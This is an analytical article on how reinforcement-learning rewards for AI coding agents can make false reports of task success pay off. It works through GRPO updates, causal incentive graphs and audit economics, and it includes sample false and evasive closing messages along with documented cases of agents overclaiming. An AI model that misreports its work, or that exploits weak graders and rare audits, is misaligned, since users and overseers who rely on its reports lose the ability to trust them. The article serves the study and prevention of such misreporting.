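# Report-dependent rewards and when misreporting a task outcome pays off for an AI agent

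## How agents are trained and what their reports say

A language-model agent is software that works through a task in many steps, with a large language model choosing each step. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands in that text and returns the results as more text. This is how a coding agent opens files, edits them and runs tests, and how a customer-service agent looks up an order and issues a refund. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message or runs out of time.

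People increasingly read an agent's report in place of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, and agents that resume a long job in a fresh session with only the earlier notes. In either setting, a developer or agent can rely on a false report for a long time before anyone checks it. Training can make such reports more or less common, depending largely on what determines the reward.

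In the notation of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), one attempt at a task is the sequence

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_0$ is the task prompt, each $a_t$ is something the model wrote, and each later $o_t$ is what the environment returned, such as a file's contents or an error message. Researchers call this sequence the trajectory or the transcript. The agent's report, its own account of how the task went, is usually the last item, $a_T$, but it can also be a pull-request description (the note that accompanies a proposed code change), a log or a summary field.

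The final state is what the work leaves behind, such as files, database entries and test results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to show how this differs from the agent's report. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Two attempts can leave the same final state even if one ends with a report of success and the other with a report of failure.

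A grader turns the attempt into a score. It can be a program that runs tests, a language model with a list of criteria, a separately trained reward model, or a person. Graders inspect the final state, the transcript, or both.

### How training changes the model

Most of a model's training happens before it works as an agent. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any document, including bug reports and commit messages, but it has no consistent tendency to do what a user asks.

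In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations of the behaviour they want and train the model to reproduce them token by token. To train the bug-fixing agent described in *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two other models try to fix thousands of software bugs, discarded every attempt that failed the tests, filtered the rest for length and difficulty, and trained their own model on what remained.

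In preference training, people say which of two answers they like better, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, describes the reward model's purpose as reflecting human preferences, which is different from checking whether code runs.

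In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating demonstrations. A grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the high-scoring ones. Preference training commonly works the same way, with the reward model as grader. Song and colleagues use a test suite as the grader. Some tests reproduce the bug, and others check that what already worked still works. The reward is 1 if the agent's code change passes every test and 0 otherwise, except that an agent that runs out of time or steps gets half the reward if its code passes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses +1 for success and −1 for failure.

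The step from a score to a changed model goes through the policy gradient. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out the formula, which in a lighter notation is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t \,\nabla \log p(w_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to change the model's weights to increase a quantity fastest. $p(w_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability that the model writes token $w_t$ in the context $c_t$, which is the task and everything so far. $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than some baseline. The update makes the token more likely in that context if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

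Song and colleagues sample four attempts per bug and compute each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If one attempt finishes and passes while the other three fail, the passing attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1 and each failed attempt gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that bug.

Their method is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares attempts at the same task. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO gives the same advantage to every trainable token the model produced in an attempt and leaves out text that came from the environment. A closing message consists of the model's own tokens, so it gets the same advantage as the code edits in that attempt, whether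 or not they fixed the bug.

### One failing test, four closing messages

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program's date parser, which fails on two-digit years, and to make all 40 tests pass. The agent rewrites the part that handles years and runs the tests. Two-digit years now work and 39 tests pass, but the test for 29 February fails. The agent tries two more edits, but neither helps, and its budget is nearly gone, with one message left to write.

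- A false claim: "I fixed the date parser and all 40 tests now pass."
- A silent omission: "I rewrote the year handling in the date parser, and two-digit years now parse correctly."
- A hedged account: "I rewrote the year handling. Most dates should now parse correctly, though some edge cases may need another look."
- A plain admission: "Two-digit years now parse correctly. 39 of 40 tests pass. The 29 February test still fails and I did not find the cause."

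The code is the same in all four cases. Yang and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, in which the work stays the same and the report is overstated, faithful or over-hedged.

Each sentence of the hedged account is defensible, but the account presents a failure that the agent has seen three times as a mere possibility. Hedges can also be too weak. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had tested a rebuilt plugin only against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and told the user that it "should start normally". The user tried it at once and it hung. More hedging is not always better, since a report that withdraws every claim to be safe also leaves out the fact that 39 tests pass.

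### False by which standard?

"All 40 tests now pass" can be false against three different things.

One way to check an agent's report is to compare it with the final state of the environment. For example, a report that all tests pass is false if a test fails when the suite is run on the code the agent left behind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses this standard to define "false success" as a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. The standard requires no knowledge of how the agent worked, but for the same reason it cannot catch a false statement about the work itself, such as a claim to have run the suite twice after running it once.

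An agent's report can be checked against its own transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) does this with a test suite called OverclaimBench. It counts an agent as overclaiming when evidence in the agent's context contradicts its final response, regardless of the agent's intentions or the quality of its work. An agent that writes perfect code and reports "I ran all 40 tests and they pass" without running them has therefore overclaimed, even though it is right that the code passes.

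The remaining standard is what the agent believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes honesty, which is whether a model's statement matches its belief, from accuracy, which is whether that belief matches the truth. Belief is the hardest standard to apply because it can't be observed directly. The benchmark infers it from the model's answers and checks that the model holds it consistently.

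The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. A true statement can therefore be a lie. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his captors by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding there. The definition also requires the speaker to believe the addressee is a person so, oddly, an agent's false message to an automated grader would not be a lie unless the grader is a go-between for someone else, as a cash machine is for a bank.

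A report is an overclaim whenever the transcript contradicts it. An omission is a report that contains nothing false but leaves out the failure. An honest mistake is a false report that the agent believes and the transcript doesn't contradict. For example, an agent might run all 40 tests, see them all pass, and report that they pass, when one of them fails at random in about one run in ten. There are borderline cases between all of these categories.

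An agent can overclaim without lying. If a test suite prints 600 lines with a failure on line 312, and the agent reports that everything passes without ever having registered the failure, the report is an overclaim because the transcript contradicts it. It is not a lie, since *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. To tell the difference, an outsider could give the model the same transcript afterwards and ask whether any test failed. A wrong answer would suggest a real oversight, but a right answer would show only that the model can find the failure when asked, not that it had found it when it wrote the report.

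Agents blur the line between an overclaim and an honest mistake when they filter out evidence before reading it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a linter (a program that checks code for errors and bad style) and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error, and it emerged that the linter can print that summary line alongside error messages. Nothing the agent had seen contradicted its report, so a strict contradiction test would probably not flag it. Yang and colleagues count the report as unfaithful because they also count claims that go further than the records support, though they grant that missing support does not make a claim false. Their rule seems better for someone who has to rely on the report. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper on standards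 for AI speech, defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have understood this. The term fits this case because the agent could have read the whole output.

A short answer can turn an omission into a false claim. The silent message in the date-parser example is not a lie on the traditional view, because lying requires a statement. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, it is at worst an attempt to mislead by saying something true. Suppose the agent had written only "Done." Since the request was to make all 40 tests pass, that answer would falsely claim that they all did. An agent in Yang and colleagues' collection wrote "Done" after merging changes, passing 225 tests and pushing the result to a branch that the user's pull request did not track. Each step succeeded, but the changes did not reach the pull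 request, so the claim was false whether or not the agent should have known.

A *misreport* is any report that gives a false picture of the outcome or the work, either by making a false claim or by leaving out a failure. The term applies regardless of what the agent believed or wanted.

### Falsehood without intent

Because of that neutrality, reinforcement learning can strengthen a false report in a model that has no aim of deceiving anyone. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the date parser and the February test still fails after each one. In its closing message, the agent claims success twice and admits the failure twice. This difference can arise without any motive, since models choose their words with some randomness. Suppose also that the grader sees only the message and gives 1 for a claim of success and 0 for an admission. With the same subtraction as before, each claim gets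 1 − 1/3 = +2/3 and each admission gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The update makes "all 40 tests now pass" more likely the next time a test fails. The gradient formula contains rewards and token probabilities but no term for what the model believed.

Yang and colleagues cite the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, a simulator that predicts what a tool would return to an agent. A judge scored its predictions, and the simulator learned to insert assurances of success into them. This raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. It would be a stretch to call this deceit, because the simulator had no work of its own to misreport and no user to fool.

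An agent trained this way could still come to deceive deliberately. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines intention purely in terms of behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if getting that effect is its reason for choosing one policy over another. In the date parser example, one could test for intention by guaranteeing that the user accepts the code whatever the message contains, then letting the agent adapt. If the agent then admits the failure, it had claimed success in order to get the code accepted. If it still claims success, habit is the more likely explanation.

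Some definitions would also call this habit lying. *Truthful AI* defines a lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no optimisation for truth. Training that keeps whichever message earns more reward arguably does this selecting, even if the model has no belief or intention behind the message. The traditional definition requires both, so it would not count such a message as a lie. The label makes no difference to a user about to merge a broken date parser, and under either definition the remedy in training may be to stop rewarding the claim.

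## The condition under which a false claim of success pays

To stop rewarding false claims, a developer has to know whether the reward depends on what the agent reports. One way to test this is to send the grader the date parser as the agent left it, with 39 of 40 tests passing, once with each of the four closing messages. If the score changes with the message, the reward depends on the report.

In symbols, let $s$ be the final state, $\tau_{<T}$ everything in the trajectory before the closing message, and $m$ the report. A reward $R$ is *report-dependent* if, for some $s$ and $\tau_{<T}$ that can occur, there are two reports $m$ and $m'$ with

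$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \tau_{<T}, do(m)] \neq \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \tau_{<T}, do(m')]$$

If no such pair exists, the reward is *state-only*. A state-only reward can still depend on how the agent worked, for instance by deducting for extra steps, as long as the wording of the report doesn't affect the reward.

The definition uses an expectation because graders can be inconsistent. For example, a language model may score the same submission differently on two runs. The $do$ means that someone swaps the report and changes nothing else. Logs of past attempts can't replace this intervention. Even if a test suite alone sets the reward, attempts that end in "all 40 tests now pass" will earn more on average than attempts that end in an admission of failure, because agents that fixed the bug mostly say so.

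### A path from the report to the reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for such dependence in a system's design before anyone runs it. The method represents the system as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose nodes include a decision and a utility (here, the reward). In one example, a recommender chooses posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change those opinions.

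Their term for this is an *instrumental control incentive*. The agent has one on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}\,]$$

$\mathrm{pa}$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $U$ is the utility it gets. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if $X$ behaved as though the agent had chosen $d$, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. The inequality therefore isolates what the agent can achieve through $X$ alone.

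Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits a control incentive on a variable $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. For a closing message, the decision is what to write and $X$ is the text of the report. If a test suite sets the reward, a path runs from the code through the test results to the reward, but no path runs from the report to the reward, so changing the report's wording cannot increase the reward. If a language model reads the message before scoring the attempt, a path runs from the report through the model's score to the reward.

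A causal diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numerical relationships consistent with its arrows would produce it. A path is therefore necessary for the incentive but not sufficient. Suppose a grader reads the closing message only to deduct a tenth of a point if it runs past 200 words. The agent then has an incentive to be brief, but a false claim of success earns no more than an admission of failure of the same length. Another grader might compare the message with the test results and add points when they match, which gives the agent an incentive to tell the truth. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that applying it requires knowing the causal relationships first.

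The graph can still help identify a remedy. In the recommender example, the incentive to change opinions disappears if the system earns utility for the clicks a separately trained model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. The equivalent for a coding agent is to base the reward on test results instead of the user's approval, which the agent's report can sway. Everitt and colleagues warn that their fix works only if the prediction leaves out the effect of earlier posts on the user. Similarly, if a language model read the agent's report before writing the tests, the report could again affect the reward.

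*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive, which concerns what optimal policies would gain, from an agent's intention. An agent can still make false claims that earn it no extra reward.

### The gain after a known failure

Whether a false claim earns more than an admission of failure depends on probabilities and reward sizes as well as on the arrows in the diagram. Suppose the agent has failed, knows it, and must either claim success or admit the failure. The grader accepts a false claim with probability $q$, and an accepted claim earns 1, the same as a real success. A claim the grader catches earns $-p$, where $p$ is from here on a penalty, not a probability. An admission earns $h$ on average, which may be above zero if the grader gives partial credit for 39 passing tests or for candour.

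A false claim then earns $q - (1-q)p$ on average. The gain from misreporting is that amount minus what an admission would have earned:

$$G = q - (1-q)\,p - h$$

This is positive exactly when

$$q > \frac{p+h}{1+p}$$

In the simplest case, $p$ and $h$ are both zero, so the agent gets nothing for an admission or for a claim that fails. The gain from a false claim is then $q$, so claiming success has a higher expected reward than admitting failure at any acceptance rate above zero, even one in a thousand.

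Suppose the grader accepts 30% of false claims and gives 0.1 for an admission. Without a penalty, the expected gain from a false claim is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With a penalty of 0.5 for rejected claims, it is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.15, so admitting failure has the higher expected reward. The penalty raises the threshold to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, which is above the acceptance rate of 0.3.

| Penalty $p$ | Reward for admitting $h$ | Acceptance rate above which a false claim pays | Gain at $q = 0.3$ |
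|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.80 |

A penalty deters false claims less when the grader accepts more of them, because it applies only to the claims the grader catches. Raising the penalty $p$ by 1 lowers the gain from a false claim by $1-q$, which is 0.7 if the grader accepts 30% of false claims but only 0.05 if it accepts 95%. If admitting failure earns nothing, the penalty needed to remove the gain is about 0.43 in the first case and 19 in the second. Raising the reward for admitting failure, $h$, lowers the gain by the same amount whatever the value of $q$.

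A negative reward for failure does not necessarily penalize lying. Suppose a grader gives +1 for success and −1 for any failure, whether the agent admits it or the grader discovers it. In the formula, $p = 1$ and $h = -1$, so the threshold is zero, the same as with no penalty. A false claim is risky only if the agent receives a lower reward for being caught than for admitting the failure.

The acceptance rate also varies from task to task, so an average can be misleading. For example, with $p = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, a grader might accept 80% of false claims on the third of tasks that are hardest to check and 5% on the rest. The average is 30%, and an agent that claimed success after every failure would lose 0.15 per failure compared with admitting them all. But on the hard-to-check tasks, a false claim gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6. An agent that can tell which tasks are hard to check does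 best by lying about its failures on those and admitting the others. A developer who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that the penalty was large enough.

### When the agent is unsure whether it succeeded

Agents often do not know whether they have succeeded. The date parser might pass every test the agent can see while a hidden test checks something else. Let $c$ be the agent's probability that the work is good, and assume that the grader always accepts a true claim. Claiming success is then better than declining to claim it if

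$$c + (1-c)\,[\,q - (1-q)\,p\,] > h$$

If the grader catches every false claim and pays nothing for declining, $q$ and $h$ are zero and the condition becomes

$$c > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

With a penalty of 3, the agent should claim success only if it is more than 75% confident, but with no penalty it should do so at any confidence above zero.

If the grader accepts some false claims, the agent needs less confidence to benefit from claiming success. With a penalty of 3 and an acceptance rate of 0.3, the required confidence drops from 75% to about 64%. If the acceptance rate passes 0.75, the threshold in the last row of the table, the agent does better to claim success even when it knows that it has failed.

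### Guessing and abstaining

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers follow the same rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why language models confidently state invented facts. Most tests of these models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a test asks for someone's birthday, even a date picked at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

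Their proof that abstaining is never optimal starts from the fact that an abstention always scores 0. The test-taker knows that some answer scores 1, and there are finitely many possible answers, so at least one must have a positive probability of being right. That answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds whatever the test-taker believes, so even a perfectly calibrated model, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, maximizes its expected score by guessing.

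The preprint proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which is the rule above solved for the penalty. A target of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

A peer-reviewed version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has the corrected figure and adds that deducting $L$ for an error creates the same incentive as awarding $L/(1+L)$ for an abstention. A penalty of 3 with no reward for an admission therefore leads to the same choice as a reward of 0.75 for an admission with no penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI specifies only that a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. That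 ranking does not determine when to answer, because it fits any confidence threshold between 0 and 1, depending on the numbers.

The argument applies less directly to agents, because a question-answering model's answer is also its report, whereas an agent produces both work and a report on it. Kalai and colleagues list SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, among the tests that give no credit for "I don't know", since it only checks whether the code change passes unit tests. A model that leaves the code unchanged and says it couldn't fix the bug scores 0, so it should always submit its best attempt. But the unit tests don't check the closing message, so the model can add "this probably doesn't work" without lowering its score. The argument therefore explains why an agent would submit doubtful work, but it explains an overconfident report only if a grader reads the report.

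A guess also doesn't have to be a lie. The proof requires only some chance that the answer is right. An agent that has watched a test fail has no such chance, so it gains from claiming success only if the grader makes a mistake. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders may sometimes score bluffs as correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the argument about guessing, adds that such graders favour longer answers and often miss subtle errors in fluent text. These mistakes raise $q$ above zero.

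The 2026 paper also tested whether models adjust their guessing to a stated reward. It put 4,326 factual questions, each with the scoring rule appended, to four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

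A separate experiment in the paper shows how ordinary scoring discourages caution. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducted a point for each error. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change. This pressure comes from developers choosing between models and methods, so it is less direct than a reward that updates the weights.

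The argument establishes that guessing is rewarded, but not how much real models guess because of that reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point in a reply framed as an experimental complement to the work of Kalai and colleagues, who name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate them empirically. The reply compares prompts about obscure but real items with prompts that have no answer. The model's ability is nearly the same in both, while the honest response differs. False reports of success need a similar comparison, since an agent may claim that all tests pass because it overlooked a failure or because training rewarded the claim.

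Changing the reward gives more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with an added reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the role of $h$ in the formula, but only for answers to questions, not for accounts of long tasks.

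### Cheap talk and costly checks

Economists have studied similar problems for decades. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, define cheap talk as communication in which messages do not affect anyone's payoff directly but can influence a decision that does. Sobel and Crawford (1982) introduced the standard model in an earlier paper of the same title. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then determines both their payoffs. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better, and in that sense learns more, when their preferences are more similar.

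Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if sender and receiver want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. They also show that if the two have directly opposed interests, every equilibrium leaves them no better off than meaningless messages would. An agent rewarded whenever the grader accepts fits neither case, because it wants acceptance whatever the state of the code. If claims of success won acceptance more often than admissions of failure, the agent would always claim success, and a rational grader would therefore ignore its claims. If agents fix only 30% of bugs, a grader that accepts only work more likely to be good than bad would then reject everything, including the real fixes.

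Cheap-talk theory therefore implies that widespread false claims should make the grader more sceptical and lower $q$, an effect that the gain formula leaves out. But this effect depends on a receiver with rational expectations, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. A grader in reinforcement learning is often a fixed program or a language model with fixed instructions, so it may accept false claims as readily at the end of training as at the beginning. The gain then persists until a developer notices and changes the grader.

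Most graders can also check some of what an agent reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where an agent can lie freely, to verifiable disclosure, where it can withhold information but cannot lie. A coding agent whose grader reruns the visible tests falls between the two. The grader may catch a false claim that "all 40 tests now pass", but the agent can still leave out a problem that those tests do not cover.

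*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm that knows its own profits and an outside investor who can learn them only through an expensive audit. In Townsend's basic model, the best contract resembles a bond, where the firm pays a fixed amount and is audited only if it says it cannot pay. The investor audits bad news because the firm would like to understate its profits and pay less. An AI agent is tempted to overstate its success, so the checks should target claims of success, and admissions of failure can be accepted unchecked.

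Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than certain ones, because the threat keeps the firm honest while most of the auditing cost disappears. He writes the requirement as an inequality: the firm's expected utility from reporting truthfully must be at least as high as from reporting anything else. The gain formula gives the equivalent for an agent. If a grader audits a share $a$ of success claims without error and accepts the rest, then $q = 1-a$, and false claims have no positive gain when

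$$a \ge \frac{1-h}{1+p}$$

If admitting failure earns nothing and the penalty for a false claim is 3, auditing a quarter of claims is enough to remove the gain from a false claim. A penalty of 19 lowers the required share to one claim in 20, and a penalty of 99 lowers it to one in 100. Townsend observes that if there is no limit to how much a penalty can hurt, audits can be arbitrarily rare.

His audits, however, never make mistakes. If an audit detects only half of all failures, the grader needs twice as many audits, and if the audit cannot detect a particular failure, no penalty will deter a false claim about it. Audits can also wrongly penalize truthful reports. Suppose the grader audits every claim with a test suite that fails correct code one time in ten, and the penalty is 19. An agent that truthfully reports a success then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1 on average and would do better to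 report a failure. Auditing only one claim in 20 raises that average to 0.9, which is another reason to check at random.

### How training finds a gain that nobody calculates

In both economic models, the parties know the rules and work out their best response. A trained AI model may not know the rules, or may fail to work out its best response to them. The four models that guessed too often at a penalty of 9 did so even though the prompt stated the rule. An agent in reinforcement learning usually isn't told the rule at all, and the scores affect it only afterward, through changes to its weights.

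The formula still matters because training does the averaging. Let $x$ be the probability that the model claims success after a failure. Its expected reward after a failure is

$$J = x\,[\,q - (1-q)\,p\,] + (1-x)\,h$$

and the slope of $J$ with respect to $x$ is exactly $G$. If a single adjustable weight $\theta$ sets $x$ through the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability, the gradient is

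$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = x(1-x)\,G$$

The sign of $G$ determines whether false claims become more or less common, even if the model knows nothing of $q$, $p$ or $h$.

This condition holds only on average, and real training works from small samples. The problem is worst when audits are rare and penalties are harsh. With a penalty of 99 and one audit per 100 claims, the expected gain from a false claim is zero, yet 99 out of 100 false claims earn a full point. Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts fail, and two claim success while two admit failure for a reward of 0. Without an audit, each claim gets an advantage of +1 and each admission gets −1. If an audit catches one of the claims, that claim gets only about −1.7, because the penalty also widens the spread. The penalty was meant to offset 99 undetected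 false claims, but after this scaling it offsets fewer than two. Training therefore pushes the model toward false claims even though the expected gain is zero.

The speed of learning depends on the factor $x(1-x)$. For the same gain, a model that already claims success after half its failures learns about 25 times as fast as one that does so after 1 in 100. If a model never makes a false claim during training, the grader has none to reward, so the model does not learn to make them even when they would earn it more reward.

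## Rewards that read only the final state

Some developers train agents on a state-only reward alone, which makes the gain from misreporting zero.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a training recipe of this kind. Together AI, a cloud-computing company, and a team called Agentica trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, as a coding agent by reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 real software tasks. The agent can run shell commands, search and edit files, and call a "finish" tool that ends the attempt. The training system then runs some of the project's tests on the code and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes verified task completion as the recipe's only reward. Over 200 training steps, the share of problems the agent solved in one try on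 SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 23% to 42%.

Such rewards are still in use. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a reward for final success alone as its baseline.

### Why the report's gradient averages to zero

On average, GRPO does not make claims of success more likely across all attempts, including failed ones, even though it reinforces the closing messages of successful attempts, which mostly claim success.

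Take an attempt at the moment when the agent has made its last change to the code. The final state can no longer change, so the advantage $A$ is already settled, even if nobody has run the tests yet. Let $\pi(m)$ be the probability that the model now writes the report $m$, given everything earlier in the attempt. Averaged over all the reports the model might write, their contribution to the policy gradient is

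$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,A\,\nabla \log \pi(m) \;=\; A \sum_m \nabla \pi(m) \;=\; A\,\nabla \sum_m \pi(m) \;=\; A\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

The first step uses the identity $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$ and takes $A$ outside the sum, because $A$ is the same for every report. The rest follows because the probabilities add up to 1 for any model weights.

For example, suppose one of four attempts at the date parser passes and three fail. Each failed attempt gets an advantage of −1/3, whether the model admits the failure or falsely claims success. The model claims success after 70% of failures, and a single weight $\theta$ sets that probability through the logistic function. Before scaling by the learning rate, a false claim lowers $\theta$ by 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.10, and an admission raises it by 1/3 × 0.7, or about 0.23. False claims are more common but move the weight less, and the two effects cancel on average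 because 0.7 × 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.23 are both about 0.07.

The result doesn't depend on the agent knowing whether it succeeded, so it also holds for hidden tests. It covers everything the model writes after its last change to the state, including any private reasoning about what to report. It also holds when tests are unreliable. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists tests that pass or fail at random as a source of noise in the reward, but that noise doesn't depend on the wording of the report.

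Individual updates still change the report, because they cancel out only on average. Li and colleagues propose a method that could remove this noise. It returns to a chosen step in an attempt, samples a different action, plays out the rest of the attempt again, and uses the difference between the two final rewards as the advantage for that step. If a developer applied this to the closing message, both versions would end in the same state and earn the same reward, so the advantage would always be zero.

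### What a penalty for drift does

Many recipes also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The reference has reporting habits of its own, from pretraining, imitation and preference training. At the closing message, the model then maximizes

$$\sum_m \pi(m)\left[R(m) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)}\right]$$

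$R(m)$ is the expected reward if the model writes $m$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)$ is the probability that the reference model would write it. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical.

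To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_m \pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is greatest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

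If the reward ignores the report, that factor is the same for every message and cancels against $Z$. The optimal reports are then exactly the reference model's reports. With two possible messages, a false claim and an admission, the formula for the probability $x$ of a false claim becomes

$$\frac{x^*}{1-x^*} = \frac{x_{\text{ref}}}{1-x_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{G/\beta}$$

where $G$ is the gain from misreporting. Suppose the reference model claims success after 20% of failures and $\beta$ is 0.1. With a gain of 0.3, as for a grader that accepts 30% of false claims and has no penalty, the optimum is to claim success after 83% of failures. With the gain of −0.15 that came from adding a penalty of 0.5 and a reward of 0.1 for admissions, the rate falls to about 5%. With a state-only reward, it stays at 20%.

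The DeepSWE recipe has no drift penalty, so every reporting habit earns the same reward. The average gradient on the report is still zero, so training doesn't favor any change in the habit, but nothing pulls the model back if the habit changes by accident. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write a single GRPO update in much the same exponential form, with the old model in place of the reference and the advantage in place of the reward. Each update therefore starts from wherever the last one left the model.

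### Neither lying nor honesty

A state-only reward therefore teaches an agent neither to lie about failures nor to report them honestly. Training should leave a model's reporting habits unchanged, whether it previously admitted most of its failures or always claimed success. The training system has the test results that would expose a false claim, but it never compares them with the report.

Smyth and colleagues describe a related risk. If a model in training nearly always completes the work it reports, it behaves the same whether its objective is to complete work or to claim completion. The difference appears only after deployment, when a task is hard enough that claiming completion is much easier than doing the work.

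An agent's reports can still become more reliable because it fails less often. Suppose an agent claims success after every success and after 20% of failures, both before and after training. At DeepSWE's starting solve rate of 23%, it would falsely claim success in 15% of attempts, and 40% of its success claims would be false. At DeepSWE's final solve rate of 42%, those figures would fall to 12% and 22%. A user would find the agent more trustworthy even though it misreported the same share of its failures. Comparisons of honesty before and after training therefore have to look at failed attempts separately.

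### When declaring the work finished affects the reward

The derivation assumes that the final state is fixed before the agent writes its report. In many systems, though, the attempt ends when the agent declares the work finished, so the declaration can affect the outcome.

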